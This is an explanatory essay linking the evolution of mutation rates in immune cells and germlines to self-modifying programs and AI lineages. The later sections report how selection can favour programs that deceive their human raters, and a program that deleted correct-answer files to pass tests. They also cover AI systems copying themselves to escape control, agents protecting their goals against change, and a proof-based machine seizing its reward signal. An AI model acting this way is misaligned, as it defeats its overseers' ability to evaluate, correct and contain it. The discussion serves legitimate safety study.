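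Successful B cells also seem to lower their own mutation rate. Merkenschlager and colleagues (2025), in *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation*, found in mice that cells with strongly binding antibodies divide more often but mutate less per division. Most changes make an antibody worse, and a cell may divide six times before its descendants compete again. At 0.7 mutations per division, only about 1.5 per cent of those descendants would keep the original antibody. Halving the rate would raise the share to 12 per cent.

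The process can fail by producing antibodies against the body itself. T cells respond to the fragments that a B cell displays, and cannot directly detect what else its antibody binds. A B cell that binds DNA may pick up DNA attached to a viral protein, display fragments of the protein, and receive help from a T cell that recognises the virus. Antibodies against DNA are typical of lupus, an autoimmune disease. When researchers reversed the mutations in some of these antibodies from patients, the antibodies no longer bound DNA.

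When the shield fails, AID can damage genes that control growth, or break DNA in a way that joins such a gene to an antibody gene. This can cause lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. In Burkitt lymphoma, the growth gene *MYC* ends up beside an antibody gene and stays switched on. The cell can then multiply without help from T cells, so its growth no longer depends on the quality of its antibody.

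### Keeping changes in body cells out of inheritance

A person's children do not inherit these antibody mutations. In most animals, the cells that will become eggs and sperm (the germline) separate from the other cells early in development. The biologist August Weismann argued in the late nineteenth century that only changes in germline cells can pass to offspring. B cells can therefore mutate rapidly throughout life, and each child still starts with an unmutated set of antibody segments. However, useful changes are lost too. A mother's antibodies protect her baby for some months, but the baby does not inherit the improved genes that produced them.

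Germline cells also mutate unusually slowly. According to de Manuel and colleagues, the human male germline gains single-symbol mutations about ten times more slowly than nerve cells do. Rates in other tissues range from about 9 new mutations per cell per year in the bile ducts to 56 in the lining of the colon. De Manuel and colleagues expect selection for accuracy to be strongest in the germline, because a mutation in an egg or sperm ends up in every cell of the offspring.

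The separation between the germline and the rest of the body is incomplete in some organisms. A plant's flowers grow from the same shoots as its leaves, so a mutation in a growing shoot can reach its seeds. Germline cells can also compete with one another. The mutations that cause Apert syndrome, in which bones of the skull and fingers fuse, help sperm-producing stem cells multiply, so they become more common in the sperm of older men even though they harm the children who inherit them.

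### Evolution strategies that adjust their own step size

Engineers can let an algorithm's mutation rate evolve in much the same way. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then students in Berlin, began to develop evolution strategies, which search for the best values of a list of numbers, such as the measurements of a nozzle. In the self-adaptive version, each candidate carries its *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, together with its own mutation size σ (unrelated to Eigen's σ). An offspring inherits both with random changes:

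$$\sigma'=\sigma\,e^{\tau z_0},\qquad x_i'=x_i+\sigma' z_i$$

Each *z* is a separate random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant τ, often about 1/√*n*, determines how fast the mutation size σ changes. With 100 numbers, τ is 0.1 and σ typically changes by about 10 per cent per generation. The algorithm changes σ first and then uses the new value to change the numbers, so an offspring's score depends partly on the mutation size it carries. The evaluator scores only the numbers, so a good mutation size spreads because it tends to produce good numbers, much as a mutator spreads with a beneficial mutation.

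The best mutation size depends on the distance to the target. Suppose a parent is at distance *R* from the best solution in *n* dimensions, and the algorithm keeps only the best of its ten offspring. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54, so that offspring moves about 1.54σ towards the target. It also moves about σ√*n* sideways, which adds roughly *n*σ²/(2*R*) to its distance. The average progress per generation is therefore

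$$1.54\,\sigma-\frac{n\sigma^2}{2R}$$

This is greatest when σ = 1.54*R*/*n*. The table uses *n* = 100.

| Distance to the target | Progress with σ fixed at 1 | Best σ | Progress with the best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 32.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A lineage with a fixed mutation size improves slowly at first and then stops well short of the target. A lineage can keep improving if its mutation size shrinks as it gets closer. Self-adaptation roughly achieves this without measuring the distance to the target. It works better when the algorithm discards all parents each generation, because otherwise a candidate that found a good solution by luck but has a poor mutation size can survive for a long time.

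Self-adaptation can also shrink the mutation size too early. Near a mediocre solution, small changes do less damage than large ones, so selection favours candidates that barely change, and the search may stop there. Programmers often set a minimum mutation size to prevent this. In a later method, covariance matrix adaptation, individual candidates no longer control the mutation size. The algorithm increases it when successive steps point in similar directions and reduces it when they tend to cancel out.

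### When selection settles on too little mutation

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether selection finds the mutation rate that is best in the long run, in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*. They first evolved digital organisms at a range of fixed mutation rates to find which rate led to the most adaptation, then let the rate itself evolve. The evolved rate settled far below the best fixed rate across a wide range of settings, even though they had chosen conditions that should have helped selection find the best rate.

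Researchers suspected that fitness valleys, where a lineage must get worse before it can improve, were keeping populations from evolving mutation rates close to the best one. Populations did evolve such rates on a simple landscape without valleys, but not when the researchers added valleys to it.

The harm from mutation is immediate, but the benefit of crossing a fitness valley may come much later. Suppose a lineage gains 0.1 harmful mutations per offspring and a competitor gains none. By the formula for asexual lineages, the competitor grows about 10 per cent faster per generation, so after 100 generations the ratio of its numbers to the first lineage's has risen about 22,000-fold. If crossing the valley typically takes 1,000 generations, the mutating lineage will probably have disappeared before it benefits. In Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, a single mutation could still bring a large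 improvement.

### Programs that write their own variation operators

An evolution strategy lets the size of mutations evolve but fixes the procedure that makes them. In 2001 the computer scientist Lee Spector introduced autoconstructive evolution, in which each program also contains the code that produces its offspring. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes this as a step beyond adjusting mutation rates, because the mechanisms of reproduction and variation evolve inside the individuals.

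Spector's first system, Pushpop, used Push, a programming language in which programs can handle code as they handle numbers. Each program answers a set of test problems and also builds code for its offspring, for example by copying parts of itself and rearranging or replacing others. The system then selects parents by how well they solved the problems. If an inherited change makes a program vary its offspring more usefully, those offspring are more likely to score well, and they inherit the new method.

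The easiest way for a program to avoid bad offspring is to copy itself exactly. Exact copies would keep their parent's score and could fill the population, which would end the search. Pushpop therefore did not allow them. This rule is not enough on its own, because a program can satisfy it with trivial changes.

For years, autoconstructive systems did not solve hard problems. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector et al., 2016) described a version that solved at least one difficult programming task. It used a selection method that preserved diversity, and it rejected new programs whose offspring were not varied enough. Records of the runs suggested that the methods of variation changed during a run, but Spector and colleagues compared only single successful runs and called the evidence anecdotal. The experiment does not show that evolved variation works better than well-designed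 fixed variation.

### The variable part, the shielded part and the selector

These systems use similar methods to limit what mutation can change. Each has a part that varies, a part that varies little or not at all, and a selector that the varying part cannot edit.

| System | Variable part | Shielded part | Selector | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody maturation | Variable regions of antibody genes | Constant region and most other genes | Competition for foreign material and T-cell help | Mutated growth genes cause lymphoma |
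| Animals with a separate germline | Genomes of body cells | Genomes of eggs and sperm, which mutate slowly | Survival and reproduction of whole animals | Harmful mutations multiply among sperm stem cells |
| Self-adaptive evolution strategies | Candidate numbers and mutation size | Update rule and τ | Scoring function and selection rule | Mutation size shrinks too early |
| Autoconstructive evolution | Problem-solving code and code that makes offspring | Programming language and rules on variety | Test problems and selection rule | Programs copy themselves almost exactly |

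Lenski's bacteria have no comparable protection for their repair genes. A mutator raises the mutation rate of the whole genome, including the other genes that control mutation. Autoconstructive evolution deliberately lets the procedure that programs use to make offspring vary, and AI agents that edit their own improvement procedure are similar. The rules that keep such a lineage from ceasing to change or losing its function must then lie outside the programs.

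A shielded part can still evolve, but more slowly and through a different selection process. The genes for AID and for the constant region change through mutations in eggs and sperm, and selection acts on them through the survival and reproduction of whole animals.

Placing the selector out of reach prevents variants from tampering with it, but does not ensure that it rewards the right thing. The GenProg variant that deleted the files of correct answers is an example of tampering. T cells, however, can help a B cell whose antibody attacks the body even though the B cell has not altered the T cells. In a model by Lo and Zhao, agents generate variants of themselves and keep those scored highest by an evaluator with the wrong target. Generating more variants makes the agents approach that target faster, while their measured performance continues to improve.

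## Mathematical models of programs that design their successors

Most of the results so far treat mutation as a random copying error. A program that designs its successor changes the code deliberately and may replace all of it at once, so some of those results no longer hold.

### Biological assumptions that fail

| Usual assumption in biology | Programs that design their successors | Result that relied on the assumption |
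|---|---|---|
| Mutations are random, and most do harm | A capable designer may improve its successors on average | Copying tends to degrade a function |
| Each mutation changes little | A successor may share almost no code with its parent | Offspring of a robust genotype are likely to work |
| A mutation is as likely as its reversal | Design mostly runs in one direction | Large populations become more robust than the average genotype |
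| Every symbol has its own chance of error | Copying is almost exact, and designers choose what to change | Longer code is harder to maintain |
| The set of genotypes is fixed and finite | The set is practically unlimited | The population settles into a stable mixture |

Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or run forever. But the set is so large that a lineage may never return to an earlier program. It may therefore never reach the kind of equilibrium that Eigen's equations describe.

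Lineages of programs can also merge. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that developers share improvements between lineages. This sharing could restore a function that one lineage has lost, much as recombination does in φ6.

The error threshold survives in a more general form. Like any trait that copying can destroy, a function that nothing restores lasts only if its carriers' fitness, *f*, multiplied by the share *r* of their successors that keep it, exceeds the growth factor *g* of programs without it:

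$$rf>g$$

Eigen's condition is the special case in which *r* is *qⁿ*, the chance of copying every symbol correctly. At one error per 1,000 symbols, only about one in 22,000 copies of a 10,000-symbol program is exact. A good designer might rewrite all 10,000 symbols and still preserve the function in nine out of ten successors. A fitness advantage of just over 11 per cent would then be enough to maintain the function, regardless of the code's length.

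But successors may not design as well as the programs that made them, so *r* can change from one generation to the next. A function that gives a 20 per cent advantage persists only if *r* stays above 83 per cent. If the first program preserves the function 90 per cent of the time and each generation is a tenth less reliable than the last, *r* falls to 81 per cent in the second generation. Measuring how well one program preserves a function is therefore not enough to predict whether its lineage will keep it.

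### Harris's tree of programs

Harris replaces the fitness landscape with an endlessly branching tree. A single root program proposes successors, they propose successors of their own, and no program ever appears twice. Program *m* proposes program *n* with probability *Qₙₘ*, which depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness, *fₘ*. They might base it on performance at a task or on their own judgement. If *yₙ(t)* is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

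$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. A's lineage doubles in the first generation and then stops growing, and B's lineage overtakes it after five generations.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program *n* and let *Zₙ(s)* be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. The exponent is the average growth factor per generation in the long run:

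$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

The exponent is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. If growth never settles, Harris uses upper and lower limits instead. A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. Each branch therefore either keeps the root's exponent or falls to a lower one, and a branch that falls shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

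In one of Harris's examples, the root program has fitness 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. A successor's fitness differs from its parent's by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A lineage that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2. If a lineage's first step is the worse one, later improvements cannot raise its fitness above 1. Although half of all successors are worse than their parents, the lineages that last are those that improved in the early generations.

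Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program proposes only one possible successor, the tree is a single chain, so selection has no variants to act on and fitness can fall towards zero. In Price's equation, the covariance is then zero and all of the change in fitness comes from the transmission term. Harris notes that it may seem odd for a program to design worse successors, but that a temporary loss could be a step towards a later gain.

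### Preserving fitness and locking it in

One way to limit the decline is to require every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris calls this requirement η-preservation, and a program could meet it by sometimes proposing itself. Harris proves that under this requirement, a program with fitness *f* has a lineage exponent of at least η*f*. The proof counts only successors that are at least as fit as their parents. Their number grows by a factor of at least η*f* every generation, and the full lineage can't be smaller.

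This result has the same form as the general error threshold, with η in place of *r*. If η is 0.5, a program with fitness 3 founds a lineage that grows at least 1.5-fold per generation in the long run, so it will outgrow any rival that grows more slowly than that. The guarantee covers only fitness, and a successor could achieve the same fitness by behaving differently.

Preservation does not make mean fitness converge. Harris's counterexample has a main line of programs with fitness 1. With η = 0.5, half of each main-line program's successors continue the line. The other half are side programs, which have fitness 0 in odd generations and, in this version, 0.5 in even ones. Half of the successors of a side program with fitness 0.5 match it, and the rest have fitness 0. After the early generations, the population alternates between two states:

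| Generation | Share with fitness 1 | Share with fitness 0.5 | Share with fitness 0 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.400 |
| Even | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.625 |

The geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.625 is 0.5, the minimum that η-preservation guarantees. The fittest programs always persist but never become a majority, because half of their successors are always worse.

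Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to produce a locked copy with probability at least η. A locked copy is a successor that has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, mean fitness converges to *f*\*, the highest fitness reachable in the tree.

The proof uses a threshold *a* between (1 − η)*f*\* and *f*\*. One group contains all locked copies with fitness above *a*, and the remainder contains all other programs. The remainder can't grow by more than a factor of *a* per generation. Its members with fitness *a* or less leave at most *a* successors each. Its other members are unlocked programs, and at least a share η of their successors are locked copies that join the high-fitness group. They therefore leave at most (1 − η)*f*\* successors each in the remainder, which is less than *a*.

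Locked copies never return to the remainder. Since *f*\* is the best reachable value, some program in the tree has fitness above *a*, and its locked copies multiply by a factor of more than *a* every generation. The high-fitness group therefore takes over, and mean fitness ends up at *a* or higher. This holds for every *a* below *f*\*, so mean fitness converges to *f*\*.

Convergence may be slow. Suppose that *f*\* is 2, η is 0.1, and locked copies with fitness 1.95 start at a millionth the size of the rest of the population. If the rest grows 1.9-fold per generation, the locked copies need about 530 generations to match it in size. Eventually, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer improve.

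The model also leaves out chance losses. It treats the population as continuous amounts, so even a 1 per cent probability always produces some locked copies. In an actual population, a new best program that left two successors would have only about a 2 per cent chance of leaving a locked copy. If neither successor was a locked copy and both were worse, the program's fitness could be lost.

If fitness has no upper bound, locking does not concentrate the population on good programs. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are a new design, and 89 per cent have fitness zero. If each new design is so much fitter than the last that its successors vastly outnumber those of all earlier programs, about 89 per cent of the population will have fitness zero in every generation. Mean fitness still grows without limit, because the few good programs are so fit. Harris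 proves that with locking and unbounded fitness the mean must repeatedly reach new highs, but leaves open whether it can also repeatedly fall back.

### When people reward deception

High fitness is useful to people only if it correlates with what they value. Harris treats a program's usefulness as partly random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If this average is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, expected usefulness converges to its value at *f*\*. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected result can be disastrous even while nearly all programs approach the best fitness.

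Fitness can also include a reward for misleading the people who assign it. In another of Harris's models, a program inherits its capability and its deception strategy independently, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes. Deception here means anything that raises human ratings above what the program's capability deserves, whether or not it involves a represented goal. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values, because the sum can't reach its maximum unless both do.

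Suppose capability contributes up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. Fully capable programs then multiply 10-fold per generation without deception and 12-fold with it. If honest and deceptive programs start out equally common, honest ones make up about 1 per cent of the population after 25 generations. If deception contributed only 0.1, the same decline would take about 460 generations.

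The outcome depends on deception giving programs an advantage. If people detected every deceptive program and gave it less computing power, selection would favour honesty. If they detected only some, strategies that escape detection could make the highest contribution. The model also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, although a more capable program might be better at deceiving people.

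Harris suggests basing fitness on automated tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but programs could still gain fitness by exploiting flaws in the tests, as the GenProg variant did when it deleted the correct answers. The model also omits communication between programs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code, so its results describe what selection can do in a simple case.

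### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

In Harris's model, whatever humans reward is fitness, so nothing in it can correct a mistaken reward. Lo and Zhao separate the evaluator from actual reproductive success. Each individual in their model chooses one of two actions, and the environment then takes one of two states. Everyone whose action suits the state leaves *m* offspring, and everyone else leaves none. A lineage's inherited behaviour is *f*, the share of its members that choose the first action, which succeeds with probability *p*. The lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

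$$\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage whose members all chose the more promising action would grow quickly until the environment favoured the other one, and would then die out. The growth lost by behaving differently from the optimum, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

$$R_p(f)=p\log\frac pf+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Near the optimum, regret grows with the square of the error, so cutting regret to 1 per cent of its original value requires reducing the error to about a tenth.

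In their main example, *p* suddenly changes from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way, and the rest still follow the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting. Under selection alone, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only its share of the population changes. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, closing 10 per cent of the remaining gap to the new optimum each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of their behaviour and then learn from the best one. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. The table gives the average number of generations in 200,000 simulations.

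| Regret remaining | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare. Its growth advantage is 0.081 per generation on a logarithmic scale, so it takes about 114 generations to become as common as the rest of the population. It takes roughly another 27 to reach a 90 per cent share, which cuts regret to about 1 per cent. With learning, the old lineage can improve without being replaced. If it corrects 10 per cent of its remaining error each generation, about a tenth of the original error is left after 22 generations.

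The figure of 6.2 generations for directed search depends heavily on the assumption that every variant moves towards the optimum. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so all the extra speed comes from this assumption. Real agents also propose changes that do nothing or make things worse. In this example, each added variant helps less than the one before because no variant can close more than half the gap.

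Learning can be slower than selection. When learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, regret takes 223 generations to fall to 1 per cent of its original level, compared with 145 under selection alone. But the model has no mutation, so selection alone could not produce the new optimal behaviour if no individual had it at the start.

### More search with the wrong target

Suppose that the true optimum is 0.60 but the evaluator's target is 0.55. Search and learning move the agents from 0.40 to 0.55 and hold them there. Their regret measured against 0.55 falls at a long-run rate of 0.82 per generation with one variant, or by about 56 per cent each generation. This is the same rate as with the correct target. Their true regret falls from 0.081 to 0.005 and then stops falling.

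The lineage that already behaves optimally can still replace the agents, but its remaining growth advantage is only 0.0051 per generation. By Lo and Zhao's theorem, the population's true regret falls at twice this rate in the long run, about 0.01 per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, the optimal lineage needs about 1,800 generations to make up half the population, while the agents come close to the wrong target of 0.55 in about six. Generating more variants gets the agents to 0.55 sooner but doesn't help the optimal lineage spread faster.

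The same theorem gives the results for other targets:

| Evaluator's target | Agents' true regret in the long run | Rate at which the population corrects itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

A small mistake does little harm but can last a very long time, because it gives the better lineage only a slight advantage. With a target of 0.30, search raises the agents' regret above its starting value of 0.081.

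Any correction requires both a lineage that does not follow the faulty evaluator and selection that depends on real results. Many artificial systems have neither. If the same test decides which edits an agent keeps and which agents developers copy, a lineage with the right behaviour has no advantage. The correction is also useful only if real reproductive success matches what people want, which it does not when a product spreads by being addictive.

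### Natural selection or breeding

Researchers disagree about whether AI development is more like natural selection or animal breeding. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance), all of which AI systems meet. He expects competition to favour selfish systems, because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who repay each other, and these are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits broadly, as those that expand AIs' influence at human expense. By this definition, a system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable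 successors is selfish, whatever its goals.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which individuals reproduce, and becomes feral when it escapes that control. Domesticated things can still be dangerous, since people can breed fighting dogs or build lethal weapons. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect a drive for dominance when the breeders don't want one. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without supervision would be very dangerous.

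Harris's model is a breeding model by this definition because humans control every program's fitness, but it can still select for deception. Boudry and Friederich considered the related objection that an AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They replied that such a system would have to be selfish already, and that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it. Harris's result shows how deception could build up without any initial selfishness, but it assumes that developers keep rewarding deception, which depends on how much of it they can detect.

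In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but thought that breeding offered less protection. Boudry quotes their main objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Farmers select animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because of a large difference in that ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill at a task need not bring a desire to escape, but it is weak evidence about agents that can use computers and write their own successors.

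Müller and colleagues also argue that control is already dispersed. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify it. Some users will select for engagement, for evading filters or for attacks. Boudry sees this as breeding by many people, which is how most crops and dog breeds arose, and thinks their varied preferences make it less likely that all systems will become selfish in the same way. But breeders with different aims are also less likely to preserve the original developer's objective.

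Both sides expect breeders to judge systems largely by their behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers probably can't understand the inner workings of these systems, but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison is reassuring only where failures are limited in scale, as with one dangerous dog, so that the breeder can learn from them and choose differently next time.

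Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how close AI is to escaping human control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it. If the copies also varied, as evolution requires, any incomplete attempt to remove them would favour those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

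Both sides support restrictions. Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Szathmáry and his colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control, according to a statement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem until it is turned into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. Such an assessment could measure what share of copies people approve, how often successors keep a required function, and whether the test used to choose which systems to copy measures that function.

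## Whether exact copying or proof can keep a goal fixed

Computers can nearly eliminate copying errors, which living things cannot avoid. Some people therefore expect capable AI agents to stop their goals from mutating altogether. They argue that such an agent would want to keep its goals and could do so with data storage methods that take few resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that represent their goals. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, so a change to those goals usually looks bad because its future self would work for something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The philosopher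 Nick Bostrom later called the tendency to prevent such changes goal-content integrity.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even though revenge uses resources, if others could see the desire and would leave the agent alone because of it. It might delete parts of a goal that take up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system facing destruction might accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones. This exception may be common in lineages that people breed, since developers can stop running any program whose goals they dislike.

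### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code stores data with enough redundancy to repair damage. The simplest kind keeps several copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent chance *p* of being wrong. A vote among three copies fails if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3p^2$$

With seven copies, at least four must be wrong, and the probability of this is about 35*p*⁴. In the table, *p* is one in a million and the program is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

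| Copies | Chance that the vote on a bit is wrong | Expected wrong bits in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁶ | 8 million |
| 3 | 3 in 10¹² | 24 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 0.00008 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10²³ | 0.0000000003 |

With seven copies, about one reproduction in 3.6 billion would introduce an error. By Eigen's formula, selection could then maintain a code of about 2 × 10²² bits if it had a twofold advantage over its mutants. Selection stops improving a cell's copying accuracy once the benefit becomes too small, but a designer can add another copy whether or not it helps the program reproduce.

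These figures hold only if errors are independent. If a faulty program writes the same wrong bit to all seven copies, the vote returns the wrong bit. If this happens to one bit in a billion, the overall error rate will be about one in a billion, however many copies there are.

In online debates, some people conclude that evolution would stop mattering to a superintelligent agent. One participant suggested that near-perfect copying might take a thousandth of a per cent more storage, which would be worth it to avoid descendants that work against the agent. Another warned that if the agent's original goal were wrong, exact copying would preserve the mistake and leave selection no variants with which to correct it.

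A third participant objected that the codes prevent accidental changes but do not keep a goal stable while the agent's reasoning improves. The defender of exact copying accepted the distinction, but expected an agent to risk its goals in at most a few rounds of self-modification, and probably none, before it spread. This prediction is about how agents would behave, so the arithmetic of copying is not evidence for it.

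### What identical bits leave open

A stored goal affects behaviour only through an agent that interprets it. Suppose a coding agent inherits the instruction to ask before deleting files, and its developers replace the language model that reads the instruction. The old model treated moving a file to a folder that empties every month as deletion, and the new one does not. The instruction is exactly the same, but the agent now destroys files without asking. A change in the environment can have the same effect. If the company moves its records from files to a database, the agent can erase them without asking because it isn't deleting files.

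Even exact copies can have conflicting goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), the law professor Peter Salib describes an AI that wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself. Its copy will want to maximise the amount that the copy bends, so the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system only for what that system does.

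A lineage that makes only exact copies, like the locked copies in Harris's model, cannot improve, because improvement requires edits. Once an edit is made, an error-correcting code preserves it just as faithfully whether it is harmful or good. An agent might try to protect its goal and edit everything else, but it would need to know where the goal is. Salib points out that the goals a neural network learns are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read reliably.

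In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that protected parts would work even if designers could separate them. He expects the adaptable parts of an advanced system to find ways around the fixed ones, and the system could also persuade or bribe someone to change them. This is a judgement about future systems, and he offers no experiment. The constant region of an antibody shows that shielding can work when the variable part cannot plan around it.

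### The Gödel machine

If a code cannot tell good edits from bad ones, an agent could demand a proof before making any edit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such an agent and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, its utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.

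The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's program, together with a proof that making it now would yield higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program alone would mean continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for any better rewrite the search would find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

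Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its goal only if it could prove that the change served its current goal. For example, adopting a visible desire for revenge might serve that goal by deterring attacks. This proof requirement doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of future reward signals, so a rewrite that let the machine control its own reward signal might be provably useful.

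Some changes would be easy to prove worthwhile. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is probably worth a brief interruption if the machine will run for a long time. Most changes to a working agent are harder to assess. To prove that a new way of writing software would serve users better, the machine would need axioms about what those users will ask for and how their computers will respond. If those axioms are wrong, the machine could validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

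Finding a proof can also take too long. The initial searcher runs every possible proof-writing program for a share of its time that shrinks as programs get longer. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, gets a share of 1 in 16²⁰, so the search may take about 10²⁴ times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber's guarantee of an optimal search excludes this factor because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but the initial searcher would first have to find the proof that justifies the replacement.

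Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. But engineers often adopt changes because the changes pass tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests rather than proofs.

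### The Löbian obstacle

Proof runs into a further difficulty when a successor will also make decisions by proof. Let *T* be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and write □*P* for the statement that *T* proves *P*. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } P$$

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove □*P* → *P* (if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true) only when it already proves *P*, even though the assertion seems harmless. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes the special case where *P* is a contradiction. Then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

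Suppose an agent acts only when a formal theory *T* proves the action safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, but to conclude that the action will be safe, it also needs to know that *T*'s proofs of safety are correct. By Löb's theorem, it can establish this only for actions that *T* already proves safe. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, but a successor is useful mainly because it can find proofs that its parent has not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

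The agent can get around the obstacle by adding an axiom that *T* is correct. It can then trust a successor that uses plain *T*, but that successor cannot trust another like itself. A lineage that starts with ten such axioms, stacked, could approve ten successors, each with one axiom fewer than its parent, and would then have to stop. Later proposals avoid part of the problem by letting an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning.

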